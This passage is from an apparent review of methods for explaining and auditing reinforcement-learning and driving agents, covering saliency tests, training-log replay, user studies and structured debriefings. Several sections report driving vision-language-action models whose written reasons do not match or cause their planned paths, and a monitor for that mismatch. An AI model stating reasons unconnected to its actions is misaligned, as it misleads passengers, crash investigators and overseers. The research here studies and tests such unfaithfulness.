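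The results for Ms. Pac-Man show how much the scores depended on these choices. Higher scores are better, and the last column gives the scores for a map of random noise.

| Output measured, and how the screen was covered | Black squares | Blurring | SARFA | RISE | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| Advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
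| Q-value, random pixels | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Advantage, random pixels | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.22 |

SARFA tries to isolate what matters for the chosen action, and RISE covers many random combinations of patches. When black covered the screen, the black-square method found what mattered for the Q-value and SARFA found what mattered for the advantage. When random pixels covered it, the black-square method did worse than a random map. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map beat every method on the advantage when random pixels covered the screen, although the results varied widely between game states. Switching the black squares to grey raised the black-square method's score on the third row from 0.54 to 2.98, but it then did only about as well as a random map when black covered the screen.

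The inconsistency is more striking because Huber and colleagues had tuned each method's settings on this same kind of test. A map of this type measures how sensitive an agent is to one particular way of removing things. In most Atari games, black is close to the background colour, so blacking out a ghost is a fair imitation of a maze without the ghost. A street has no such background, so covering a cyclist with a black square puts a strange object in the road.

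### Replaying a driver's mistakes

A saliency map concerns the scene in front of the agent, but a developer may also want to know where a preference came from. *D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) traces a driving agent's choices to particular mistakes it made in training. The agent drives in the CARLA simulator and stores its Q-values in a table, with one entry for each combination of situation and action. Seven coarse features define the situation, including speed, position in the lane and the gap to an object. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent picks one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It earns reward for each metre of progress, loses 100 for leaving the road, and loses 1 for minor hazards such as touching the lane edge.

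Each step of training changes a single entry in the table. With a log of every step, the researchers can rerun all the updates and get exactly the same table, or change some of them and see how the table changes. They call a logged step a bad experience if it involved a safety or task event. One replay skips all the bad experiences in a stage of training. Another keeps them but removes their penalties, so the log still records that the car left the road and the episode ended, but without the penalty of 100.

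The agent trained in six stages, and the last stage combined a 232-metre loop with a parked vehicle and a pedestrian. The table shows how many times the agent reached the goal in 40 test starts.

| Stage | Full agent | Bad experiences skipped | Penalties cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 34 | 32 | 10 |
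| Full task | 33 | 0 | 0 |

In the loop and pedestrian stages, cancelling the penalties did more damage than skipping the experiences. This makes sense because an agent that repeatedly drives off the road without a penalty still collects the reward for progress on the way. The two zeros in the last row may come partly from changing so much of the log, rather than from which experiences were changed. Bad experiences made up over a fifth of the updates in that replay, and the researchers didn't try removing the same number of ordinary updates.

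To explain a single decision, they used starting points from which the full agent succeeded and an altered one failed. They looked at the altered agent's last ten decisions before the failure and picked the latest one at which the full agent would have acted differently. Then they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that changed the full agent's decision when either the experiences or their penalties were removed. For 46 of the 47 distinct decisions this produced, a small group was enough to make the full agent choose exactly what the failing agent had chosen, and for 25 a single experience was enough.

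In one case, the full agent steered left and braked, while the failing agent went straight with the throttle on. The explanation was a single step in training episode 435, when going straight with the throttle on in that situation took the car off the road.

| Log used for the replay | Value of left + brake minus value of straight + throttle |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| Penalty for episode 435 cancelled | 0.48 |
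| Experience from episode 435 skipped | −1.49 |

Without the experience, the agent would have preferred to go straight. The experience shifts the agent's preference by 7.63 points. The penalty accounts for 5.66 of these, and the rest of the event, including the episode ending there, accounts for the other 1.97.

The update rule shows how one accident had this effect. It lowered the value of going straight from 41.65 to 32.53. If we ignore the small reward for progress, the accident was worth −100, so the agent must have moved about 6.4% of the way towards it:

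$$41.65 + 0.064 \times (-100 - 41.65) \approx 32.6$$

The agent's step size shrinks as it repeats an action in the same situation, reaching 0.064 after roughly a hundred updates. So the agent had tried this action many times, with good results on average, but one accident was still enough to change a close decision.

Irfan and colleagues first checked whether the agent, without the experiences cited in the explanation, switched to the failing agent's action rather than a third one. It did in 46 of 47 cases. They then tested whether removing other experiences would also change the decision. Removing the same number of bad experiences from elsewhere in the log never did, but this is nearly guaranteed in a table, where most entries don't affect each other. Removing ordinary, unpenalised experiences of the rejected action in the same situation was a harder comparison, and it changed the decision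 in 6 of the 26 cases where such experiences existed. Bad experiences are therefore not always the only basis for a choice.

The third check was whether the changed decision affected the driving. The researchers let a failing agent drive up to the decision and then handed control to the full agent. The full agent reached the goal in 3 of 9 valid runs. When they first removed the experiences that explained the decision from its log, it failed in all 9. In the six runs where the full agent failed, it took over only one to four steps before the car left the road, which was too late. The direction of the result is encouraging, but it rests on three successes.

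Many of the decisions in the full task were also close to ties, with a median gap of 0.009 between the two best actions, so small changes may flip them. The researchers trained each stage only once and tested on fixed routes. More fundamentally, exact replay works only when the policy's values are stored in a table. In a neural network, one update can shift the values of many situations at once, so a developer would have to estimate the effect of an experience or retrain without it. The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether telling a developer about episode 435 would help them fix a problem.

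### Cars that state their reasons

Many recent driving systems explain their actions in words. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018), by Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, describes an early example. Newer systems, known as vision-language-action models, use camera images to generate text about the scene, then plan a path. NVIDIA's model, described in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), generates a single sentence such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", which a passenger would naturally take as the reason for the manoeuvre. *ORION* (2025), which introduced a rival model, presents that model's planned paths as following its stated reasoning and praises its "surprising interpretability".

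A stated reason can match an action without causing it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes faithfulness that one can judge by comparing the text with the action from faithfulness that one can test only by intervening. Only the second kind concerns causes. If a model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and slows down, the text may have caused the braking, or the camera image may have caused both. To find out, one has to change the text, keep the image the same, and see whether the braking changes.

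Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found that a driving model's written rationale made almost no difference to the path it planned. They built about 50,000 examples from recorded human driving, each with a written rationale and the path the human took, and trained vision-language models to produce both. Most of these agents were trained by imitation. They then trained versions with parts missing and, in one case, altered the finished agent's reasoning.

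| Agent | Planning score at 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| Complete | 92.56 |
| No reasoning | 92.58 |
| No reasoning and no camera | 92.92 |
| Complete, with the stated decision swapped for an incompatible one | 92.39 |
| No data on the car's motion or route | 54.56 |

An agent without visual input or reasoning performed as well as the complete one. The agents were mostly extrapolating from the car's speed, recent path and route. When Song and colleagues mirrored the recent path, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, the planned path also switched sides. In every output they inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original direction.

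These results reflect the training and the test as much as they reflect stated reasons in general. A car mostly carries on as it was over three seconds, so a planner has little need to reason. The rationales used for training were also written after the fact, by a language model that had access to the path the human had taken. Song and colleagues added reinforcement learning to see whether it would tie the agent's stated reasons to its driving plan. It didn't, but the rewards were only for position, speed and correct format, not for doing what the agent said it would do.

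*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested ORION and two versions of Alpamayo in CARLA. ORION scored well on agreement between its text and its planned actions. At low speeds, the two matched in 96.5% of cases where the text called for accelerating and 85.7% where it called for slowing down. The researchers then took a piece of text that ORION had written before braking and inserted it throughout another drive on an empty road.

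| Text inserted into ORION | Steps with a shorter planned path | Average change at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Its own braking text | 81.9% | −0.437 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.429 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.846 m |

The text affected ORION's path, but not through its meaning. Of the passages the researchers wrote by hand, only an instruction to accelerate made ORION brake more than usual. An auditor who checked only whether ORION's explanations matched its actions would have approved the explanations.

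Alpamayo 1.5, the later version of NVIDIA's model, scored lower on agreement, yet its text changed the planned path in the ways its meaning would suggest. On the same empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the path by 0.346 metres at two seconds, and text about a car shortened it by 0.391 metres. Text calling for acceleration lengthened it by 0.083 metres. After the researchers had kept inserting the text about a car for 5.9 seconds, the vehicle was 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Reinserting the model's own text, as a control, changed none of the planned paths. However, Alpamayo was trained on real footage. Nguyen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar simulated images may have made it rely on the text more than usual, so the true effects are probably smaller.

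In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran similar tests on real recordings. They edited each model's reasoning, measured how far the planned path moved, and subtracted the movement caused by a paraphrase. For comparison, they also blanked the cameras. In Alpamayo 1.5, rewriting the decision moved the path an average of 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres from blanking the cameras. In ORION and a fourth model, AutoVLA, deleting the text or replacing it with filler generally had more effect than changing its meaning.

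They also compared the models' unedited statements with their paths. When AutoVLA's statement was that it would go left or right, its path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset. The path matched the statement in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and 59 of 121 for Alpamayo-R1, which is no better than chance. This measure may miss some matches because it uses only the path's endpoint, and a car that swings around a truck and returns to its lane could end up slightly to either side. But for Alpamayo 1.5, the typical endpoints after "left" and "right" were just 0.01 metres apart, and returning to the lane is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

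The two studies of Alpamayo 1.5 both found that the meaning of its reasoning text affects the path, though Nguyen and colleagues call the reasoning strongly causal and Manalu and colleagues call the coupling weak. Their different tests may explain the disagreement. The first study tested speed on an empty simulated road, where little in the image could outweigh the text. The second used real scenes and found the worst mismatches in steering. It therefore seems reasonable to trust explanations of speed, such as "slowing for the car ahead", somewhat more than explanations of steering, such as "nudging left".

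It is less clear why version 1.5 responds to its text more than R1 does. Nguyen and colleagues measured effects three to five times weaker in R1 and attribute the difference to version 1.5's reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between words and actions. Manalu and colleagues say this training is the only difference between the two models. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, version 1.5 also has a stronger underlying model and more training data, and either could be responsible.

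A model's stated reasons also have to change when the scene does. Manalu and colleagues erased an object that a model had named, such as a stopped truck, from the camera images and ran the model again. The new text consistently left the object out, but the new path sometimes did not match the new text. The paper gives examples of this mismatch but no rate.

In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that understand what matters in a scene also plan better. They gave 13 models 7,285 questions, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Accuracy on the questions was almost unrelated to error in the planned path, with a correlation of −0.1. Alpamayo 1.5 planned fairly accurately but got only 36.9% of the questions right, below the 45.8% expected from guessing. This is limited evidence that planning is disconnected from understanding,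 because the benchmark counts answers in the wrong format as errors, and a comparison across models can't show whether any one of them acts on its own reasons. Chembu and colleagues also replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with contradictory text and saw no change in its path, but they tried this in only one scene.

Some of these checks could run in the car. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) concerns monitoring whether a model's stated reasoning and planned path agree during driving. Such a monitor could catch Alpamayo outputting "left" and going right, but it would have passed ORION, whose text usually matched its actions. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, recommends that future evaluations include intervention tests, such as removing a critical object from the reasoning and checking that the path changes predictably. Crash investigators would need results from such tests before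 treating a car's logged reasons as evidence of why it acted. None of these studies documents a regulator or crash investigator using an explanation of a policy.

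## Can non-experts pick out a faulty game agent?

In most of the studies so far, researchers interpreted the explanations, but a person who has to accept or reject an agent before release may know nothing about machine learning. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, developed explanations for this kind of acceptance testing in the form of altered game screens, called counterfactual states. They tried them on 60 non-experts, who had to work out which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty.

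### Generating a counterfactual state

Olson and colleagues trained several neural networks to redraw the whole screen. An existing method that edited the pixels directly had failed, either returning the original screen or covering it in specks like snow.

The agent's network reduces the screen to 256 numbers, and its last layer turns those into a probability for each action. A separate encoder compresses the same screen into 16 numbers, and a generator rebuilds the screen from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. The 16 numbers can hold everything the generator needs, so it would ignore the probabilities without additional training. To prevent this, another network learns to predict the probabilities from the 16 numbers, while the encoder learns to make those predictions wrong. This pushes information about the action out of the 16 numbers, so the generator has to get it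 from the probabilities. Changing the probabilities then changes the picture it generates.

Simply giving the new action a probability of 1 can produce an unrealistic screen. The method therefore looks for probabilities that the agent might really have. It maps the agent's 256 numbers to a point in a latent space, a space of shorter codes in which nearby points represent similar internal states of the agent. It then looks for a nearby point where the new action is likely:

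$$z_w^{*} = \arg\min_{z_w}\left\{\left\|z_w - E_w(A(s))\right\|_2^2 + \log\left(1-\pi(D_W(z_w),a')\right)\right\}$$

$A(s)$ is the agent's 256 numbers for screen $s$, $E_w$ maps them into the latent space, $D_W$ maps a point back, and $\pi(\cdot,a')$ is the probability of the new action $a'$. The first term penalises distance from the starting point, and the second rewards a high probability of the new action.

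Suppose the agent is about to shoot and "move right" has a probability of 0.1 (all numbers invented). The starting point scores 0 + log 0.9, or about −0.11. A point at a squared distance of 0.2, where "move right" has a probability of 0.6, scores 0.2 + log 0.4, or about −0.72. A point at a squared distance of 1, where the probability is 0.8, scores about −0.61. Lower is better, so the search picks the nearer point even though the new action is less likely there. The generator then draws a screen from the probabilities at that point and the original 16 numbers.

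The procedure makes the new action likely at the point in the latent space, but it doesn't show the agent the finished picture to check that it acts differently. Later measurements showed that the agent often did not. The pictures are also imperfect. One for Seaquest contained two submarines, which never happens in the game. When 30 non-experts rated Space Invaders screens from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real), the generated screens averaged 4.00 and the real ones 4.97.

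### The agent that couldn't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues needed a fault that people could not spot by watching, and they tried several. An agent that saw only half the screen played only in that half. One that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game hiding under the barriers. Masking the barriers made no difference, because the agent learned where they were. An agent that couldn't see the enemies never learned to play well. They finally masked the part of the screen that contains the agent's own ship. This agent needed 160 million steps of training, compared with 50 million for the normal agent, but reached almost the same average score.

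Participants first played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play one full episode, in which it cleared all the enemies and dodged every bullet. The researchers told them that one agent had faulty sensors, then asked which agent it was and what it could not detect: the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

After a tutorial, participants examined 20 screens in random order, ten from each agent, without knowing which agent each came from. Each screen appeared beside its counterfactual and a version with the changes highlighted. Half the participants saw generated counterfactuals. The other half saw the nearest neighbour from 25 million recorded steps, meaning the step most similar to the screen (by the agent's internal numbers) at which the agent had acted differently. Participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. They then saw a tally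 of their ticks for each agent and answered the original questions again.

| Participants (30 per group) | Generated, before | Generated, after | Nearest neighbour, before | Nearest neighbour, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the faulty agent | 17 (57%) | 27 (90%) | 19 (63%) | 14 (47%) |
| Picked the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Couldn't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Named the fault | 0 | 18 (60%) | 0 | 5 (17%) |

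The generated images probably revealed the fault because the ship never moved in the faulty agent's counterfactuals. The nearest neighbours were real screens, but they often differed from the original in many ways. They also frequently showed the faulty agent's ship in a new position, which hid the fault.

Olson and colleagues make contradictory claims about the nearest neighbours. They write that both kinds of counterfactual made participants significantly more successful at identifying the faulty agent, with p-values of 0.0011 for the generated images and 0.0009 for the nearest neighbours. Yet the number of correct answers fell in the nearest-neighbour group, and elsewhere they report that fall as not significant (p = 0.1432). The first two p-values probably come from a chi-squared test comparing the counts of all three answers before and after, which reproduces both almost exactly. This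 test detects any change in the answers, including a change for the worse. In the nearest-neighbour group, about nine-tenths of the test statistic comes from the rise in "couldn't tell" from two people to seven. The claim that both methods helped people identify the faulty agent is therefore wrong. The paper's conclusion that nearest neighbours confused people fits the data better.

The gain from the generated images is real, though the paper overstates how certain it is. The paper reports a p-value of 10⁻⁹ for the rise from 57% to 90%, but a test that accounts for each person having answered twice gives a value between about 0.002 and 0.02, depending on how many people switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

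Some of that gain could have come from the second attempt, the tutorial or the tally. But these can't explain the difference between the groups, because the nearest-neighbour group had all three and ended with 14 correct answers, compared with 27 for the group shown generated images. The comparison may still overstate the benefit of the generated images, since the nearest-neighbour alternative was sometimes misleading. A third group that only watched the videos again would have shown how much the images add to ordinary viewing.

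The images might have worked less well without the tally, which let participants combine ten uncertain impressions of each agent. One participant wrote that the bar graph of their own answers influenced them most, and people in pilot studies felt overwhelmed when they could go back through the individual examples.

Another problem is that the researchers adjusted the generator for the faulty agent. To make the changes easy to see, they doubled their usual weight on the part of training that removes information about the action from the 16 numbers. Participants may therefore have noticed differences between the two sets of pictures that had nothing to do with the ship. An auditor would not know in advance which agent needed the stronger setting.

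Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. All 60 said the explanation was useful, including the 30 whose accuracy did not improve. An earlier study with a similar generator, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), relied on opinions alone and gave a much less clear result than the fault-finding task. Thirty people rated their understanding of a normal agent before and after seeing counterfactuals. The rating rose for 15, fell for 8 and stayed the same for 7, which was not a significant improvement.

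### Frogs with different weaknesses

Olson's participants had to choose between two agents and among four possible faults. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) asked the more open question of whether people can tell from short video summaries what an agent is good and bad at. They trained three agents to play Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road and then a river by jumping on logs. One agent was carefully tuned. The second could see cars from much further away, which made it too cautious. The third lost 10,000 points for drowning, instead of 200, and gained only 5,000 for reaching the far bank, so it learned to stay out of the river.

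| Agent | Average level reached | Lives lost in river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost by running out of moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Sees too far | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fears water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

These totals come from 2,000 test games per agent. The researchers then made 11 types of summary. Some showed the agent's best moments, meaning situations it valued at least as highly as anything that could come next. Others showed its worst moments, or situations it met often or rarely, and some combined two of these. The analysis covered 77 online participants, who each saw six types of summary with the three agents side by side. The researchers called the agents "players" so that participants would think they were watching people. Participants said where each player spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced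 levels and whether it needed help.

The table shows how much the answers about practice differed from where the agents died, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different).

| Summary | Tuned | Sees too far | Fears water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best moments | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Worst moments | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Best and worst | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
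| Frequent and rare situations | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

A summary of the best moments gave an accurate impression of the good agent and an inaccurate one of the over-cautious agent, while a summary of the worst moments did the reverse. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that showing only good or only bad behaviour creates false expectations, and that a mixture of frequent and rare situations works better. A developer's highlight reel could therefore mislead an auditor. But mixing does not guarantee accuracy, since the summary of best and worst moments was less accurate about the tuned agent than a summary of either kind alone.

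The study is weaker evidence that people recognised the faults, because its measure of accuracy leaves out the main signs of those faults. It counts deaths by location but not lives lost by running out of moves, which made up 70% of the over-cautious agent's losses. The agent that avoided water never entered the river, so it never died there, and a participant who correctly said it needed practice on the river would have been marked wrong.

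The scores for overall ability have a different problem. For the agent that feared water, the error was 0.99 out of 1 for almost every summary, both on whether the agent could reach advanced levels and on whether it needed help. The error measure compares the spread of people's answers with the spread of the agent's results, and when the results don't vary, it is close to 1 for nearly any set of answers. This agent's results didn't vary, because it reached level 1 and lost all three lives in every game. We therefore can't use these scores to judge whether participants saw that the agent needed help.

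### Asking to see particular behaviour

A fixed summary may also leave out the situation a viewer wants to check. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, built a system that lets people ask for particular kinds of clip. Their main test agent drives on a simulated highway. The user picks a start, an end and a condition for the stretch in between from drop-down menus, and the system turns these choices into a formula. A request for clips that start in lane 1 behind another car, show the agent getting out from behind it at some point, and finish in lane 4 becomes:

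$$(\text{lane 1} \wedge \text{behind}) \wedge F\,\neg\text{behind} \wedge F G\,\text{lane 4}$$

Here $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", $F$ means "at some point" and $G$ means "from then on". A search program reads recordings of the agent until the pattern is complete, then reads backwards to find where the clip should start. The system doesn't need access to the agent's network, which would suit an outside auditor.

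People without training in logic could mostly understand the menus. Forty took a test of six multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and about 90% answered correctly on four of the six. Most errors came from the condition for the middle of the clip or from confusing "behind" with "in front of".

The fault study was much smaller, with 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. The faulty agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, and then began trying to hit other cars. Participants knew about the collisions and had to find the trigger. They watched two clips of the fault and suggested possible triggers, then used their assigned system to check those suggestions.

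| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first suggestions (0–3) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer (0–3) | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger among first suggestions | 2 | 4 |
| Exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |

Rachum and colleagues observe that ASQ-IT's advantage appeared only after repeated checking, and the results confirm this. However, the early deficit is not good evidence against the system, because both groups made their first suggestions after watching two supplied clips, before using either system on this agent. Amitai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the systems caused the difference and that the groups are too small to test it.

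The scoring also exaggerates the later reversal. Participants who included the exact trigger among several suggestions got 2 points, but the final answer had to be a single trigger, which could not earn 2. Three of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had started with 2, so their scores had to change. One rose to 3 and two fell to 1.

The way people worked is more informative than the averages. One ASQ-IT user first thought the car was trying to catch up with faster traffic, then found the right trigger after running nine queries and watching 72 clips. Three HIGHLIGHTS users had the right trigger but abandoned it for a vaguer one. They could not request the clips that would have settled the question, such as the car above another car but in a different lane. Checking an idea requires cases where it might fail, and a fixed summary may not contain any. These observations plausibly explain why queries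 help, but they don't measure how much, since there were only 13 participants and a researcher interviewed each of them as they worked.

### From planted faults to unknown ones

Researchers choose which faults to plant, and Olson and colleagues rejected faults that were obvious on video and kept one that was not. This was reasonable for their purpose, but it means the rise from 57% to 90% shows only that counterfactuals help with at least one fault, not how often they would beat watching the agent play. Recruiting more participants would not change this, since everyone judged the same pair of agents.

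Planted faults also tend to match the options that participants are given. "Ship" was one of four boxes that Olson's participants could tick, and the trigger in the highway study combined two items from ASQ-IT's menus. If the car had instead become dangerous above a certain speed, users could not have asked for clips at that speed, an option that several participants in the usability study wanted.

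Rachum and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their proposed benchmark, which will use faults they design. They warn that success on it would be evidence about those faults, not about those that occur in deployed systems, such as errors in the data pipeline or mismatches between the software versions used in training and operation. Real bug reports could supply more representative faults, but a real bug is often hard to separate from the details of its project.

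Olson's participants knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, so the study doesn't show how often the same images would make people reject a sound agent. None of these three studies measured this false alarm rate. Suppose this rate were 20%, and auditors caught 90% of faulty agents. If 50 of 1,000 agents were faulty, auditors would reject 45 faulty agents and 190 sound ones, so only about one rejection in five would be correct.

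Failure to find a planted fault may be better evidence about real audits than success is. The people with nearest-neighbour images knew that one of two agents was faulty and could pick the cause from a list of four. They still did no better than before at picking out the faulty agent, so an auditor with the same images and none of those hints would be unlikely to do better.

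## Does a structured review help people find faults in a strategy-game agent?

Olson's participants had a tally of their own answers as well as the altered screens, and the tally may account for some of the benefit. Researchers at Oregon State University took this idea further by giving assessors a fixed review procedure based on army debriefings. They used it mainly with an agent that plans ahead, whose reasoning people can check one step at a time.

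### An agent that plans ahead

The game, Tug of War, is a custom version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two players each have one base in the top lane and one in the bottom lane. Every 30 seconds, at a "decision point", each player can spend money on buildings in one lane. Each building then produces one unit per round (a marine, baneling or immortal). The units march and fight automatically. A player wins by destroying an enemy base. If all four bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

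The agent uses two neural networks. The transition model predicts what the battlefield will look like after both players have bought. The other network estimates the chance of winning after a given purchase. The agent uses it to rank purchases and also as its evaluation function, which judges the situations at the end of its look-ahead. At each decision point, the agent considers its 20 most promising purchases and 10 enemy purchases against each. For each resulting situation, it then considers 5 of its own purchases in the next round and 3 enemy purchases against each. This produces a tree with up to 3,000 situations one minute ahead. The agent uses the minimax rule, which assumes that the enemy will do whatever is worst for the agent.

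Suppose an agent estimates that buying marines gives it a 0.9 chance of winning against one enemy purchase and 0.4 against another, while buying an immortal gives 0.7 and 0.6 (invented numbers). It compares the worst cases, 0.4 and 0.6, and buys the immortal. But if the 0.6 depends on a damaged base regaining health, which the game doesn't allow, the true figure might be 0.3, and marines would have been the better choice. An assessor can spot the impossible recovery without knowing which purchase is best.

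*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents an interface for exploring these trees. Because the agent computes its choice from the tree, the tree is faithful in a way that a saliency map is not. But the networks that supply the individual predictions remain opaque.

Three of the system's main software developers and two of the agent's designers used the interface to look for flaws. They worked together for about four hours on 13 games that the agent had lost. The interface first showed only the line of play that the agent considered best, and they opened up alternatives from there. They soon stopped examining the early rounds, where nearly every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. They looked at moments just before that estimate dropped sharply, and at moments when it varied widely between purchases.

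The transition model had several flaws. It predicted that a nearly destroyed base would regain health, and that the enemy would have two immortals without a building to produce them. It also predicted different numbers of marines in the bottom lane depending on what the players bought in the top lane, although the lanes are independent. The evaluation function also had flaws. In one tree, the agent's base had in effect been destroyed, which ends the game, yet the agent predicted another round and estimated some chance of winning. In another, two almost identical lines of play led to opposite predictions about which enemy base would fall.

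Once the team had described a flaw as a broken rule, they could search for it automatically. Their script looked for bases that regained health and found this error shortly before the agent's defeat in four of six lost games.

Nobody had planted these flaws, so the case study is closer to real debugging than most of the earlier experiments. But the assessors had built the agent, and no comparison group looked for flaws without the tree. Because the assessors examined only lost games, we can't tell whether the errors caused the losses or were just as common in wins. They suggested more training as a remedy but did not report trying it. The flaws they found were mostly violations of rules that any player knows. A subtler error, such as a win probability of 0.7 that should have been 0.6, would look normal in the tree.

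Lam and colleagues warned that without a structured procedure, searching such large trees could be like looking for a needle in a haystack.

### A debriefing for agents

The US Army devised the After-Action Review in the mid-1970s to debrief soldiers after training. A leader asks what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to do better. Mai, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping It "Organized and Logical"*, adapted the method to assess reinforcement learning agents. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) expanded this work in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*. The original method has mostly been used to assess people, and they cite a meta-analysis of 61 studies of it that found a moderate benefit overall.

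The version for AI has seven steps. A facilitator explains the rules of the assessment, then the agent's objective. The next four steps form a loop, which the assessor repeats for each decision or group of decisions under review:

| Step | What the assessor does |
|---|---|
| Review what was supposed to happen | Says what should happen in the next round or rounds |
| Identify what happened | Watches the game and describes it |
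| Examine why it happened | Gives a reason, notes anything good, bad or interesting, then sees the agent's explanation |
| Formalise learning | Says whether they would let the agent make such decisions and what they would change |

In the last step, the assessor draws conclusions from the whole session.

This order helps because someone who has already written down "marines" can't easily claim afterwards that they expected an immortal. They can also compare the reason they gave for a purchase with the agent's explanation.

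Dodge and colleagues first tried the procedure with 11 students who knew strategy games but had taken no classes in AI. Many said it kept their thinking organised, though one felt experienced enough not to need it. These comments are evidence only of satisfaction, and there was no comparison group. Some participants read too much into the trees. One felt certain that the agent was trying to destroy the enemy's bottom base, but the agent looked only two rounds ahead and the tree showed no such long-term plan.

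The second study separates the effect of the explanation from that of the procedure. All 22 participants followed the procedure, but some saw the full tree and others saw a version cut off after the agent's first purchases, with only an estimated value for each purchase. Both versions came from the same agent, so its decisions were identical.

| | Full tree | Cut-off tree |
|---|---|---|
| Statements informed by the explanation | 48 | 20 |
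| Of these, bug reports | 9 | 4 |

The reports also differed in content. In all four from the cut-off group, people disagreed with the agent's strategy, for example by asking why it had not spent its money. People with the full tree could also spot wrong predictions by comparing them with what happened next.

These counts don't show how many faults people found. The researchers had no list of known faults to check the reports against, and they counted a comment as a bug report even if it only said that the explanation was confusing. Ten of the 21 people with usable screen recordings only panned and zoomed their tree, so they saw only the part that the researchers had chosen to display at the start.

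### The same tree with and without the procedure

Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, instead kept the tree the same and varied the procedure. They recruited 65 people who had at least ten hours' experience of strategy games and had taken no classes in AI or machine learning. They assigned 33 to the review procedure and 32 to a control group by coin flip. In online sessions of about two hours, participants watched the planning agent play Tug of War. They knew the agent would lose and had to find problems in its decisions and reasoning.

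Participants examined trees from two decision points, each containing five known bugs. The bugs had all occurred naturally, but the researchers exaggerated nine of the ten because people in pilot tests rarely found some of them. For example, the agent predicted it would have 21 marines in a lane where it had only four buildings to produce them.

Both groups had the same tutorial and did part of the review, predicting the agent's next purchase and describing what it then did. The procedure group also had to say why they thought the agent had acted that way and what they would change, and to answer similar questions about each problem they reported. They could label each problem, and they had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, while the control group could move around freely. The study therefore measures the effect of this added structure. It can't show whether predicting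 first helps, because everyone did that.

| Average per participant | With procedure | Without procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Each bug was worth two points, one for marking the right place in the tree and one for describing the bug correctly. Recall is the share of the 20 available points that a participant earned. Precision is the number of points earned divided by twice the number of reports.

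The procedure almost tripled recall, and more people found each of the ten bugs with it than without it. Khanna and colleagues overstate this result when they write that the procedure made people almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, because their figure of 5.9 is an odds ratio. If 30% of one group and 10% of another find a bug, the first group is three times as likely to find it, but the odds ratio is 3.9.

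Precision also rose, so the procedure did more than encourage people to report everything they saw, but this result is less certain (p = 0.046). The procedure group still submitted more reports that earned no credit. Its average participant submitted 13.2 reports and earned the equivalent of 2.3 complete bugs, which leaves about 11 reports without credit, compared with between five and six in the control group. Not all of these were false alarms, because reporting the same bug twice earned no extra credit, and a real flaw missing from the researchers' list would presumably have earned none either.

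The procedure group also spent significantly longer on both decision points. The procedure may help because its extra questions give people more reason to keep looking, but a control group that had to search for as long might have narrowed the gap. It is also unclear which part of the procedure mattered. Participants who used labels based on concepts from the game, arithmetic or AI tended to score higher, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.54. The labels may have helped them spot patterns, or people who already understood the tree may have written better labels.

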